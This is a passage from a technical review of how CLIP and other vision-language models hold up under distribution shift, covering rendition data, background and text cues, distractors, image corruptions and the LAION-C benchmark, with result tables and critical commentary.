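They then trained CLIP models from scratch on datasets of equal size. The table gives average accuracy on the filtered test sets. The natural test sets are ImageNet's validation images, ImageNetV2, ImageNet-A, ObjectNet and the photographs in DomainNet, a collection that shows the same classes in several styles. The rendition test sets are ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and DomainNet's paintings, clip art, infographics, sketches and quick drawings.

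| Training data (57 million images each) | Natural images (%) | Renditions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| LAION-Natural | 39.7 | 17.8 |
| LAION-Natural with 13 million images replaced by renditions | 39.0 | 40.8 |
| LAION-Natural with 16 million images replaced by renditions | 38.6 | 42.1 |
| Random sample of LAION-200M | 37.0 | 39.6 |

Replacing 13 million natural images with renditions more than doubled accuracy on renditions and lowered accuracy on natural images by less than one point. Model size, loss function and number of images stayed the same. Mayilvahanan and colleagues did not control which objects appear in the two sets, so the renditions might also have shown more of the tested classes. But that would probably have raised accuracy on natural images too, which instead fell slightly. The 17.8% accuracy on renditions after training on LAION-Natural may be slightly too high, since at 98%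 precision about a million images in that set could be something other than natural photographs.

The two experiments are compatible. Removing near-copies of the test images from the training data makes little difference as long as millions of other renditions remain, but removing all renditions cuts accuracy on renditions by more than half.

Mayilvahanan and colleagues go further and write that web-scale training "merely creates the illusion of OOD generalization" (OOD means out of domain). For renditions, the evidence supports most of that claim. The models trained only on natural images were much closer to the line for ImageNet-trained models on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch. But 17.8% accuracy is still far above chance with hundreds of classes, so some knowledge carries over from photographs to drawings.

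The claim is too strong for natural images. On ImageNetV2, ImageNet-A and ObjectNet, models trained on LAION-Natural had about the same effective robustness as models trained on unfiltered LAION data. Renditions therefore can't explain CLIP's 40-point lead over the ResNet-101 on ObjectNet. Web photographs may show objects from more angles and against more backgrounds than ImageNet's do, but this experiment can't test that idea because it treats all photographs as one kind of image.

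### The best mixture of photographs and renditions

Mayilvahanan and colleagues also varied the proportion of renditions while keeping the total number of images fixed. They give the best ratio of renditions to natural images as between 1:3 and 1:1 in their text, but as between 1:1 and 3:1 in a figure caption. One is presumably an error, but the results in the table don't show which, because they only cover ratios up to about 1:2.6.

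An even mix falls within both ranges, so it is a reasonable starting point for someone who cares equally about both kinds of image. A related experiment, which added renditions to a fixed set of natural images, slightly supports the version in the text. Models that started with more natural images needed far fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on renditions. The best ratio also depends on the images the system will process, so someone who expects one drawing per hundred photographs would probably do better with fewer renditions than the ratio that works best when both kinds count equally.

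### What carries over to larger models

All these models used ViT-B/32, a fairly small image encoder, and none trained on more than 57 million images, while OpenAI's CLIP had seven times as many. Mayilvahanan and colleagues see no sign that their result would change at larger scales. Natural-only models reached around 0.4 times the accuracy of equally large mixed-data models on most rendition test sets, and this ratio stayed about the same from 4 million to 57 million images. They also cite the earlier finding that effective robustness depends on the kind of training data, not the amount.

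The ratio's stability over a 14-fold range is decent evidence that it would hold over the next factor of seven, but weaker evidence that it would hold for models trained on billions of images. A direct test would be expensive because, at the rate at which these filters kept images, getting 400 million natural ones would require about 1.4 billion web images without near-duplicates. Larger models do provide some indirect evidence. When Shi and colleagues controlled for accuracy on LAION images, the effective robustness of ready-made OpenCLIP models on sketches disappeared, as one would expect if the models learned about sketches from LAION.

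So large models probably also owe much of their accuracy on drawings to drawings in their training data. It is less certain that they would lose the same share of that accuracy as smaller models if those drawings were removed.

Mayilvahanan and colleagues expect the result to apply to other kinds of shift, but this is also uncertain because they tested only style, which people can usually judge at a glance. Other shifts, such as a change of hospital scanner, are harder to label. They also kept blurry and grainy photographs in their natural set if the texture was still visible, so the experiment doesn't show how much models gain from corruptions already present in web data.

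### Outlier features in robust encoders

When a model's training data are secret, as with the original CLIP, it would be useful to find signs of robustness in the model itself. Crabbé, Rodríguez and colleagues (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP*, compared 39 models, including zero-shot CLIP models, fine-tuned versions of them and networks trained only on ImageNet. In many of the robust encoders, a few of the numbers in the final feature vector were far larger than the rest. They call these outlier features and detect them with the kurtosis of the vector h, which has d entries with mean μ and standard deviation σ:

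```
kurtosis(h) = (1/d) · Σ_i ( (h_i − μ) / σ )⁴
```

Extreme values strongly affect kurtosis because it uses the fourth power. If the entries follow a normal distribution, the kurtosis is about 3. In an invented example with 512 normally distributed entries of standard deviation 1, changing one of them to 20 raises the kurtosis to about 100.

The average kurtosis over ImageNet's test images was far above 3 in many zero-shot CLIP models and close to 3 in every non-robust model. The non-robust models included CLIP models trained on Fang and colleagues' captioned ImageNet images, so neither captions nor the contrastive loss is enough to produce outlier features. Some robust models also lacked these features, so high kurtosis is a sign of robustness, but low kurtosis is only weak evidence against it.

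The link between outlier features and robustness is only a correlation. Crabbé and colleagues suggest that large and varied training data produce both, in which case adding outlier features to a network would not make it more robust. They also note that Shi and colleagues found no clear robustness differences when they used YFCC as a second reference. High kurtosis may therefore mostly indicate that a model was trained on much broader data than ImageNet, which is already known for CLIP. It would be more informative for a model whose training data are unclear, but Crabbé and colleagues tested only shifts related to ImageNet.

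### A claim for architecture

Fang and colleagues did not include architecture among their five candidates because Radford and colleagues had already found that it made no difference to the robustness of their CLIP models. In *CLIMP*, Shabtay, Zimerman and colleagues (2026) argue that architecture can matter. Their model, also called CLIMP, is a CLIP model that replaces both transformers with Mamba networks. A transformer compares every image patch with every other patch, which they say makes it prone to picking up accidental correlations. Mamba scans the patches in sequence and updates a running summary, so nearby patches tend to influence each other more.

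Shabtay and colleagues trained CLIMP and several transformer-based models on CC12M and tested them on five variants of ImageNet. The better of two CLIMP versions averaged 35.2%, compared with 33.2% for the best transformer. The largest gain was on ImageNet-O, where CLIMP also beat a transformer-based CLIP trained on 167 times as much data. They take this as evidence that architecture can matter more than the amount of training data.

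| Test set | CLIMP, Mamba-2 version (%) | Best transformer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 37.0 | 34.4 |
| ImageNet-R | 46.6 | 47.8 |
| ImageNet-A | 15.6 | 16.3 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 27.0 | 27.4 |
| ImageNet-O | 49.8 | 40.1 |

ImageNet-O uses images of things outside ImageNet's 1,000 classes to test whether a model can detect unfamiliar inputs, whereas the other four test sets contain only familiar classes, as did those behind the 2021 claims about CLIP's robustness. Without ImageNet-O, this CLIMP version and the best transformer both average about 31.5%.

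The gain on ImageNetV2 is also weak evidence of robustness, because accuracy on that set follows ImageNet accuracy almost exactly. CLIMP may just be a somewhat better classifier. The transformer models also used a different language model to encode text, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the image encoder. All the image encoders, except that of one extra baseline, started from weights trained on ImageNet, so these results aren't directly comparable with those of CLIP models trained from scratch. CLIMP may well be worth using because it needs less memory for large images, but these results give little reason to expect it to be more accurate on renditions.

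### Buying coverage

This is fairly good news for a developer who knows the deployment conditions beforehand. If the system will have to classify drawings, adding drawings to the training data works and reduces accuracy on photographs very little. The drawings can come from existing web data. The annotator in Mayilvahanan and colleagues' experiment labelled 750 to 1,000 images an hour, so the 19,000 labels took roughly 19 to 25 hours, and the resulting filters found 16 million renditions. The same method can estimate how much of an open dataset already resembles the deployment images, before anyone trains a model.

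This works only if people can recognize the relevant images and enough of them exist. Web data include millions of drawings but probably few images from a scanner that went on sale last month. When there are too few images, the developer has to collect new ones or test the finished model on a labelled sample.

If the conditions are unknown, the developer can't choose images to match them. Adding more images of the kinds already available may still help, but less efficiently than adding matching ones. In the mixing experiments, a small number of renditions improved accuracy on renditions more than a much larger number of photographs did.

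## Reliance on backgrounds, written text and other misleading cues

A model can fail even when its training data cover every kind of input it will encounter in use. *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You* (Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry, 2024) gives the example of a training set in which 90% of the cats appear indoors and 90% of the dogs outdoors. A model that classified the animals by setting alone would be right 90% of the time in training. If the pattern reversed in use, it would be right only 10% of the time, even though it had trained on every combination of animal and setting.

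A misleading cue is a feature that goes with a class in the training data but doesn't define it, such as an outdoor setting in photographs of dogs. A model can lower its training loss by using such cues. Suppose the training data has equal numbers of cats and dogs, but an animal photographed outdoors is nine times as likely to be a dog as a cat. The model that best fits this data will multiply its odds of "dog" by nine when the setting is outdoors. If it is shown a cat in a garden, and the animal's shape alone favours "cat" by five to one, the combined odds are five to nine. That gives "cat" only a 36% probability, so the model answers "dog". If a clearer view favoured "cat" by 20 to one, the model would correctly answer "cat". Misleading cues therefore do most harm when the object itself is hard to recognise.

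Training on captions doesn't remove this incentive. If captions about polar bears mostly accompany pictures of snow, recognising snow helps CLIP match images to captions. Web data may weaken some cues by showing objects in more settings than ImageNet does, but can also add new ones. Printed words are a likely example, because the words on a poster or package often reappear in the caption. CLIP may therefore avoid some cues that ImageNet-trained networks use but rely on others that tests designed around ImageNet would miss.

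But the two sets of cues probably overlap. *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022) compares the accuracy of 89 models on images where a class's usual cues are strong and images where they are weak. Classes with a large accuracy gap in one model tended to have a large gap in others, with an average correlation of 0.69 between pairs of models. Part of this correlation may arise because images with weak cues are also unusual in other ways that make them hard for every model.

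### Failure to extrapolate and bias in the task data

Cohen-Wang and colleagues studied fine-tuned models, which are pretrained models trained further on labelled data for a task. They distinguish two ways such a model can fail. A model whose task data contain only daytime photographs may fail at night because it has to extrapolate to new lighting. The cat-and-dog model fails on familiar kinds of image because its task data are biased. Their rule of thumb is that pretraining helps with extrapolation but not with bias in the task data.

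They prove a version of this for logistic regression, a linear classifier with weights w, inputs x and labels y of 1 or −1:

```
L(w) = Σ log( 1 + exp(−y · wᵀx) )

final w = w* + (the part of the initial w perpendicular to all training inputs)
```

The gradient of L is a weighted sum of the training inputs, so training can't change w in any direction perpendicular to all of them. Suppose one input feature measures darkness and is zero in every training photograph. Training never changes its weight, so the pretrained value still affects how the model classifies night photographs. The weight on the indoor-outdoor feature ends at the same value whatever pretraining gave it, because that value comes from w*, which depends only on the task data.

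The proof covers only linear models trained to convergence. To test the rule on deep networks, Cohen-Wang and colleagues altered ImageNet in four ways. Two created bias without introducing new kinds of image: a colour tint that correlated with the label only in training, and a change in class frequencies. The other two required models to extrapolate to random tints or vertically flipped images that appeared only in testing. Compared with a network trained from scratch, fine-tuned CLIP and another pretrained model had almost no effective robustness to the biases, but substantial effective robustness to the new tints and flips.

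Existing test sets gave similar results. Among 55 pretrained models fine-tuned on ImageNet, the best had only 1.8 points of effective robustness on ImageNetV2, whose photographs closely resemble ImageNet's. For ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R, a classifier separated images that could pass for ImageNet photographs from those that could not, and pretraining helped much more on the second group. "Extrapolation" here means going beyond the task data, and the pretraining data may well have included images like those in the second group. The results are so far compatible with the finding that CLIP's accuracy on drawings depends on drawings in its training data.

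If a model has been pretrained on varied data, the fine-tuning set can be small as long as it is unbiased. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested this on CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits in which 24% of the women but only 2% of the men are blond. CLIP fine-tuned on the whole set gained very little effective robustness, measured by accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of sex and hair colour. They then paired portraits of women with edited copies that differed only in hair colour. Fine-tuning on 64 of these images gave both high accuracy and high effective robustness, even though none of them showed a man. Networks trained from scratch needed many more edited pairs to reach comparable accuracy.

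When a developer can't build such a dataset, correcting for bias during training may help. On satellite images from later years than the training data, pretraining improved robustness, as did retraining the final layer on balanced groups, and combining the two improved it most. The two methods mostly corrected errors on different images, as one would expect if they address different problems.

Zero-shot CLIP is not trained on task data, so it avoids picking up biases from that data, but it can still have learned misleading cues from the web. *Spuriosity Rankings* reports that training a linear classifier on ImageNet's labels, on top of CLIP's frozen encoder, significantly lowered effective robustness to missing cues.

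### CounterAnimal

The Waterbirds dataset, which pastes birds onto new backgrounds, can be used to test whether a model relies on the background. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) reports that OpenAI's CLIP recognised 88.3% of waterbirds on water but only 70.1% on land. For landbirds, accuracy fell from 99.1% on land to 90.5% on water. Because the birds are the same in both settings, the background must cause the difference. The pictures are artificial, however.

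*A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) introduces CounterAnimal, a dataset of real photographs from the wildlife site iNaturalist that covers 45 animal classes from ImageNet. It divides the photographs into a common group, which shows animals against typical backgrounds, such as polar bears on snow, and a counter group with plausible but less usual backgrounds, such as polar bears on dirt.

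CLIP's accuracy is about 15 points lower on the counter group than on the common group. *Concept Regions Matter* (Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi, 2025) reports 67.9% accuracy on the common group and 53.4% on the counter group for CLIP with a ViT-B/16 encoder. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues, 2025) reports a drop of 15.0 points for the larger ViT-L/14.

Wang and colleagues found that these cues affect CLIP models with various encoders and training sets but have limited influence on ImageNet-trained networks. The project page, *Do CLIPs Always Generalize Better than ImageNet Models?*, makes the broader claim that ImageNet-trained networks are more robust than CLIP. According to Agarwal and colleagues, CounterAnimal's groups were divided by CLIP's accuracy, so this comparison has the same weakness as ImageNet-A, with the roles reversed. CounterAnimal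 is therefore good evidence that CLIP has weaknesses ImageNet-based tests miss, but weak evidence that ImageNet-trained networks generally rely less on misleading cues.

Wang and colleagues argue on theoretical grounds that CLIP's contrastive loss adds no robustness to misleading cues. Larger models and better training data did help.

### How much of the drop comes from the background

Rubinstein and colleagues tested the background explanation by cutting the animals out of the photographs with a segmentation model, placing them on grey and cropping the images around them. CLIP's drop between the two groups shrank from 15.0 points to 8.5. If the background had caused the whole drop, it should have disappeared, so the animals in the counter group may themselves be harder to recognise.

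Rubinstein and colleagues identified the animal by picking the cut-out that CLIP matched best to the true label. Nobody could do this in practice, but a method that didn't use the label left a similar drop of 8.8 points. Cropping is a bigger complication because it makes the animals more similar in size, so the background may not account for all of the 6.5 points that disappeared. Imperfect cut-outs could have the opposite effect by leaving some background in the picture.

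The drop shrank only from 17.0 points to 15.2 for AlphaCLIP, a version of CLIP that also takes an outline of the object as input. This is weaker evidence against the background explanation because AlphaCLIP still receives the background and the outline only marks where to focus.

Agarwal and colleagues used a different method that leaves the photograph intact. They grouped the patches of each image into regions, blocked CLIP's attention to one region at a time, and measured how much the image's similarity to the predicted class fell. They counted an error as background-driven if the most important regions lay mainly in the background. Only 6.2% of errors in the common group and 7.3% in the counter group were background-driven. These errors affected about 2.0% and 3.4% of the images in each group, so they explain only 1.4 points of the 14.5-point drop in accuracy. Across both groups, 60.4%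 of errors were confusions between similar-looking classes, such as a jaguar classified as a cheetah.

This method probably understates the role of the background, because it measures which region supports the wrong answer but doesn't test whether changing the background would correct it. If a model classifies a polar bear on dirt as a brown bear, the bear's body may contribute most to the similarity with "brown bear". The error then counts as a confusion between similar animals, even though the model might have classified the same bear correctly on snow. Together, the two studies suggest that the background causes some of the drop on CounterAnimal, but probably less than half.

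Agarwal and colleagues also blame viewpoint and scale, whose effects they measured on COVAR, a separate dataset of edited images. To build it, they took 50 images from each of 33 ImageNet classes and used an image-editing model to place each object in 20 settings, then varied viewpoint, scale and other properties. The last two columns of the table give the percentage of errors that were background-driven.

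| CLIP model and training data | Accuracy, new backgrounds (%) | Accuracy, new viewpoint (%) | Accuracy, new scale (%) | Background errors, new backgrounds (%) | Background errors, new scale (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, OpenAI | 52.2 | 26.1 | 25.0 | 15.6 | 33.9 |
| ViT-L/14, OpenAI | 56.5 | 26.7 | 28.3 | 17.1 | 30.1 |
| ViT-L/14, LAION-2B | 59.7 | 32.2 | 30.1 | 16.9 | 35.5 |
| ViT-bigG, LAION-2B | 61.6 | 34.2 | 33.5 | 17.8 | 32.7 |
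| ViT-H, DFN-5B (378 pixels) | 65.2 | 36.7 | 39.3 | 15.9 | 30.4 |

Changing the scale roughly halved accuracy and doubled the share of errors caused by the background. Changing the viewpoint reduced accuracy by a similar amount but did not change that share much. Larger models were more accurate, but the background caused about the same share of their errors as it did for smaller models.

These results make viewpoint and scale plausible explanations for part of the CounterAnimal drop, but don't show that the two groups of photographs differ in either. COVAR also supports the original concern about backgrounds. New backgrounds alone lowered the accuracy of CLIP ViT-B/16 by an average of 24 points. The loss ranged from almost none for some classes to more than 50 points for others. Some of it may come from flaws in the edited images or from settings more unusual than any in CounterAnimal.

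Removing the background can help a deployed system, but only if the system picks the right object to keep. On Waterbirds, CLIP's accuracy on its worst combination of bird and background rose from 83.6% to 96.0% when Rubinstein and colleagues used the true label to choose which cut-out object to keep. Without the label, it rose only to 86.8%. On ImageNet-9, another background test, choosing without the label lowered accuracy from 91.9% to 88.6%.

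### Ambiguous names and text in images

Not all misleading cues are visual. Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025), in *From What to How*, looked for unexpected influences inside CLIP with a sparse autoencoder, a network that approximates each feature vector as a sum of a few components from a large dictionary. Theirs used up to 64 of 30,000 components per image. They estimated how much component j, with strength a_j, contributes to the image-text similarity s:

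```
contribution of j ≈ a_j · ∂s/∂a_j
```

Researchers flagged any component that contributed far more to a confident wrong match than it usually does for that class, then inspected the images. They found over 220 failure cases of four kinds: ambiguous words such as "crane", compound names such as "Egyptian cat", text written in the image, and misleading visual cues.

Dreyer and colleagues then tested how well CLIP's text prompts separated true images of a class from these false matches, and compared them with linear classifiers trained on CLIP's image features. The text prompts were less affected by misleading visual cues but did much worse with ambiguous names and written text. Larger models did better. Adding a template such as "an image of" helped with written text but less with ambiguous words, which is unsurprising because the template doesn't specify which kind of crane is meant.

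The choice of cases may exaggerate these differences, because searching for failures of the text prompts produces a test that is hard for them. The visual cues also included 50 that earlier researchers had found in ImageNet, and a classifier trained on ImageNet's labels is especially likely to have learned these. The direction of the results still makes sense, since a linear classifier learns from images and doesn't rely on the meaning of class names.

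A linear classifier can pick up a misleading cue from its task data. Dreyer and colleagues trained one on the features of a CLIP model for skin images and found that it treated a red hue as evidence against melanoma. Adding red to the test images lowered accuracy on melanomas from 80.5% to 59.9% and raised it on other lesions from 68.1% to 82.8%. They then retrained the classifier while randomly varying the red component of the features, so that this component no longer predicted the label. After retraining, adding red lowered accuracy on melanomas by about 5 points instead of 21.

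Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues' *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026), which covers 22 models, found that written text was still a problem. One test contains 1,000 photographs of objects with misleading labels attached, such as a sticker naming something else. Versions of CLIP fine-tuned to resist adversarial examples scored only 31.6% on this test and 34.2% on ImageNet-A, worse than ordinary CLIP on both. Training against tiny pixel changes evidently doesn't protect a model from misleading text. SigLIP 2 was the most robust model in nearly all the classification tests.

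Jia and colleagues generated pictures of ten kinds of animal in unusual conditions, such as in fog or wearing clothes. The pictures came from descriptions that a search had selected because a classifier often mislabelled the resulting images. CLIP's accuracy on these pictures was about 38%, which is therefore not an estimate of its accuracy under ordinary variation.

### Distractors and step-by-step reasoning

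Generative models can also make these mistakes. Jia and colleagues asked BLIP-2 and PaliGemma 2 questions about images with misleading text, ImageNet-A photographs and the generated animals. Accuracy fell on all three, though PaliGemma 2, which uses a SigLIP encoder, was comparatively stable. BLIP-2 did worse with an OPT language model than with a FLAN-T5 one, markedly so on the generated animals. This comparison isn't entirely fair, because one OPT version received example questions and the other BLIP-2 models did not.

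None of those models had special training in step-by-step reasoning. In *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?*, Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2026) tested whether such reasoning helps a model ignore irrelevant details. They used 506 questions, mostly about mathematics, charts and diagrams. An image generator added a true but irrelevant detail to each picture, and human reviewers checked that the right answer stayed the same. In the table, indented models are reasoning versions of the model above them.

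| Model | Original images (%) | With distractor (%) | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 80.0 | 73.7 | 6.3 |
| – MMR1 | 83.4 | 75.3 | 8.1 |
| – MM-Eureka | 81.6 | 71.9 | 9.7 |
| – R1-OneVision | 71.9 | 61.3 | 10.7 |
| – Vision-R1 | 77.1 | 66.0 | 11.1 |
| – OpenVLThinker | 82.2 | 69.4 | 12.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 84.8 | 83.6 | 1.2 |
| – Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 85.0 | 81.0 | 4.0 |
| GPT-4o | 76.7 | 69.2 | 7.5 |
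| GPT-5 | 81.6 | 78.1 | 3.6 |

All six reasoning versions lost more accuracy than their base models on the distracted images, and five ended up with lower scores, so only MMR1 was worth choosing over its base for such images. The reasoning versions had no such disadvantage on the same questions when the images had ordinary damage such as blur and noise, which suggests that poorer image perception alone doesn't explain the result.

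The models' written answers offer a possible explanation. GPT-5 mentioned the distractor in 53% of its wrong answers but 9% of its right ones, and the figures for the reasoning version of Qwen3-VL were 68% and 32%. Sun and colleagues conclude that the models often treat the distractor as evidence and use it to reach their answers. In other cases, a model that is already struggling with a question may mention the distractor only because it is describing more of the picture.

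The evidence against reasoning is also limited, since five of the six comparisons use reasoning versions of the same base model and, for Qwen3-VL, the drops differ by about 14 questions out of 506. Each reasoning version was also trained differently from its base, so the extra training, rather than the reasoning steps, might explain the difference. Testing one model with reasoning switched on and off would help separate the two.

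## Accuracy on corrupted images

A corruption is a non-adversarial degradation of an image, such as sensor noise, fog or blur from a moving camera. It can make even an ordinary object in its usual setting hard to recognise. The object and the correct label stay the same, so this is a form of covariate shift. Corruptions are convenient to study because software can add them to existing labelled photographs at any strength.

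### The ImageNet-C protocol

Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich published ImageNet-C in 2019, and most later corruption tests copy its design. It has 15 types of corruption: three kinds of noise, four kinds of blur, four weather and lighting effects (snow, frost, fog and brightness changes) and four digital effects (contrast changes, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression). Each type comes in five severities, so ImageNet's 50,000 validation images become 3.75 million test images.

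Researchers average a model's errors over the five severities of each type, and then over the types. Because some types are harder than others, many researchers first divide by the errors of a reference network, originally AlexNet, an early design from 2012:

```
CE_c = Σ_s E(model, c, s) / Σ_s E(reference, c, s)

mCE = average of CE_c over all corruption types c
```

E is the error rate for corruption c at severity s, CE is the corruption error, and mCE is the mean corruption error. In an invented example, a model has error rates of 20, 25, 30, 40 and 50% on the five severities of fog, and AlexNet has 60, 70, 80, 90 and 95%. The sums are 165 and 395, so the model's corruption error for fog is 165/395, or 42%.

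The mCE compares a model's error rates on corrupted images with those of the reference model, so it doesn't measure how much accuracy the model loses to corruption. A model that makes half as many errors as the reference on both clean and corrupted images gets an mCE of 50%, even though corruption multiplies both models' errors by the same factor. As with the natural shifts, a model can therefore look robust just because it is accurate on clean images.

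### Zero-shot CLIP on synthetic shifts

CLIP's large advantage in 2021 was on natural shifts. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (Wang, Jia and colleagues, 2024) added three synthetic shifts, including ImageNet-C, and compared six zero-shot CLIP models with four ImageNet-trained networks. On the renditions in ImageNet-R, CLIP with a ViT-B/16 encoder scored 77.8% and the ImageNet-trained ViT-B/16 scored 50.9%. On the synthetic shifts, CLIP models were less accurate than ImageNet-trained networks with the same encoder design. Automatically learning better prompts made little difference, which suggests that the problem was in the image features.

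The paper reports an average deficit of 11.8 points, but that figure combines synthetic shifts with adversarial attacks. Much of the deficit was present before any corruption, since the two ViT-B/16 models scored 66.9% and 84.2% on clean ImageNet images. Wang and colleagues describe CLIP's effective robustness outside the natural shifts as comparable to that of the ImageNet-trained networks. So CLIP lost its advantage on these tests but was about as robust as its ImageNet accuracy would predict.

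### Gaussian noise and input normalisation

CLIP encoders did look unusually weak on one corruption, Gaussian noise, which adds an independent random value to each pixel. *Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision* (Kim, Kawano et al., 2025) ranked 1,174 pretrained models by ImageNet accuracy with and without such noise. It looked closely at eight models with the same ViT-B/16 encoder architecture. When noise was added, the four trained on labels from the start all rose in the ranking, and the four that started as CLIP encoders all fell. Those four CLIP models had been fine-tuned on ImageNet, so they were not zero-shot models. In the closest comparison, noise lowered a label-trained model's accuracy from 85.1% to 74.5% and a CLIP model's from 85.3% to 67.1%.

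Kim and colleagues trace much of this weakness to a detail of preprocessing. Before an image enters the network, software subtracts a constant μ from each colour channel and divides by another constant σ:

```
z = (x − μ) / σ

noise after normalisation = η / σ
```

Here x is a pixel value between 0 and 1, and η is the noise added to it. CLIP uses values of σ between 0.26 and 0.28, while many label-trained transformers use 0.5, a convention from the Inception networks. The same noise can therefore be up to 1.91 times as large (0.5/0.2613) when it reaches a CLIP encoder. Kim and colleagues prove that, if the network after the normalisation is equally sensitive in both cases, the upper bound on how far noise can move the output grows by the same factor.

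The proof is limited evidence because dividing by a smaller σ enlarges the image's contrast by the same factor as the noise. The signal-to-noise ratio therefore doesn't change, and a network could learn to compensate. In more informative experiments, Kim and colleagues fine-tuned several encoders to recognise pet breeds, using different constants each time, and then added noise to the test images. Without noise, all the models scored between about 89% and 96%.

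| Pretraining of the ViT-B/16 encoder | Accuracy with noise, CLIP constants (%) | Inception constants (%) | ImageNet constants (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP on LAION-2B | 54.0 | 75.6 | 51.4 |
| CLIP on OpenAI's data | 70.2 | 77.3 | 58.4 |
| CLIP on OpenAI's data, then ImageNet labels | 76.3 | 87.2 | 72.7 |
| Images only, by filling in hidden patches | 72.7 | 75.2 | 71.9 |
| ImageNet labels | 88.2 | 89.2 | 87.9 |
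| ImageNet-21k labels | 91.9 | 92.6 | 92.0 |

Changing the constants helped the CLIP encoders, by 22 points for LAION-2B. It hardly affected the label-trained encoders, which stayed at least 12 points ahead of the two purely CLIP-trained ones whatever the constants. The encoder trained on images alone was about as weak as CLIP, so captions are probably not the cause of the remaining gap. The label-trained encoders' training recipe used a lot of data augmentation (altered copies of the training images), which may explain some of it. Changing the constants is easy to try when fine-tuning a CLIP encoder for noisy images, but these experiments don't show that it would help a zero-shot model, whose weights stay fixed.

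Kim and colleagues also recommend larger image patches, because averaging over more pixels cancels more noise. In their analysis, doubling a patch's side length quarters the noise energy. However, their evidence is mostly about how models' rankings change under noise. The ViT-B model they recommend as an example, which has 32-pixel patches, climbs further in the ranking than the same model with 16-pixel patches, but it classifies fewer noisy images correctly. Its accuracy fell from 80.7% to 65.3% under noise, while the 16-pixel version's fell from 84.5% to 71.2%.

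### Why LAION-C uses artificial distortions

All these tests rely on blur and noise being unfamiliar to the model. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) argue that these corruptions are now familiar to web-trained models, since the web is full of blurry, grainy and heavily compressed pictures. They searched LAION-400M for the names of ImageNet-C's corruptions and easily found similar images. If so, this is another case of domain contamination, and good scores on ImageNet-C might only reflect training on such images.

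Wang and colleagues had instead suspected that CLIP did poorly on synthetic shifts because its training data lacked such images. The two views conflict less than they seem to, because a search can show that a dataset contains grainy pictures but not how common they are. Some corruptions may also be more common online than others.

Li and colleagues therefore designed six distortions that hardly ever occur naturally, each with five intensities.

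| Distortion | What it does to the image |
|---|---|
| Mosaic | Replaces each tile of a grid with a piece of another photograph of similar average colour |
| Glitched | Shifts regions sideways, separates the colour channels and adds horizontal lines |
| Vertical lines | Redraws the image as short, bent line segments |
| Geometric shapes | Covers it with 150 to 1,000 squares, circles, stars and other figures |
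| Stickers | Covers it with 100 to 1,200 small patches from other photographs |
| Luminance checkerboard | Brightens and darkens alternate cells of a 14 × 14 grid |

The test uses 273 ImageNet validation photographs from each of 16 broad classes, such as dog, boat and chair, so random guessing would score about 6%. Applying every distortion at every intensity to each photograph produces 131,040 images.

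### How unfamiliar the distortions are

Li and colleagues support their claim of unfamiliarity partly with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares two sets of images by the means μ and covariances Σ of their features:

```
FID = |μ_A − μ_B|² + trace( Σ_A + Σ_B − 2(Σ_A Σ_B)^(1/2) )
```

The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), computed with features from a CLIP encoder, was about 70 between LAION and LAION-C and about 40 between LAION and ImageNet-C. This shows that LAION-C's features differ more from LAION's on average. It doesn't show that ImageNet-C is similar to LAION, because 40 is not zero, and both distances also include any difference between ImageNet's subjects and LAION's. FID also can't distinguish an unfamiliar distortion from one that destroys the object, because both change the features.

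Li and colleagues' other quantitative argument is that LAION-C is probably further from models' training data than ImageNet-C, because models do much worse on it than on a version of ImageNet-C with the same 16 classes. But they chose the distortions partly because models struggled with them, and set the highest intensity so that either people or a ViT-B model could only guess. At that intensity, the shapes and stickers cover more than 90% of the object. The test would therefore be hard even if its distortions were common on the web.

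Li and colleagues ran a further experiment to show that the test is solvable, and it also gives better evidence of why the model fails. They fine-tuned a large CLIP encoder on 336,000 ImageNet training images with the same distortions. Accuracy rose from 51.2% to 93.6% on vertical lines and from 69.8% to 96.8% on glitched images. Most of the information was evidently still in those images, and the model had failed because it had never learned to use it. With stickers at the highest intensity, accuracy was still only 14% after fine-tuning, so the difficulty there comes mainly from missing information.

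### People against models

Li and colleagues tested 58 vision models, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and 19 students in a laboratory. Each student saw 600 distorted images, with 2.5 seconds to view each one and then 2 seconds to pick a class, for 11,400 trials in all. The table shows average accuracy over the five distortion intensities.

| Model or observer | Mosaic (%) | Vertical lines (%) | Glitched (%) | Checkerboard (%) | Shapes (%) | Stickers (%) | All six (%) |
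|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVA, giant | 48.8 | 53.6 | 70.8 | 97.2 | 81.0 | 53.4 | 67.5 |
| EVA-02, large | 53.6 | 58.2 | 78.2 | 93.6 | 76.4 | 40.6 | 66.8 |
| CLIP ViT-L (OpenAI), fine-tuned | 52.6 | 49.8 | 68.2 | 98.6 | 55.4 | 22.4 | 57.8 |
| CLIP ViT-H (LAION), fine-tuned | 45.2 | 51.2 | 69.8 | 88.2 | 64.4 | 24.6 | 57.3 |
| ResNet-50 | 28.0 | 18.8 | 20.8 | 23.4 | 21.2 | 7.0 | 19.9 |
| GPT-4o | 42.8 | 45.4 | 65.1 | 80.1 | 54.2 | 36.5 | 54.1 |
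| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 34.9 | 37.0 | 46.2 | 84.4 | 60.9 | 38.1 | 50.2 |
| Best person | 58.0 | 55.3 | 78.7 | 63.4 | 40.4 | 35.7 | 55.2 |
| Average person | 50.8 | 43.6 | 71.0 | 53.1 | 34.3 | 29.1 | 47.0 |

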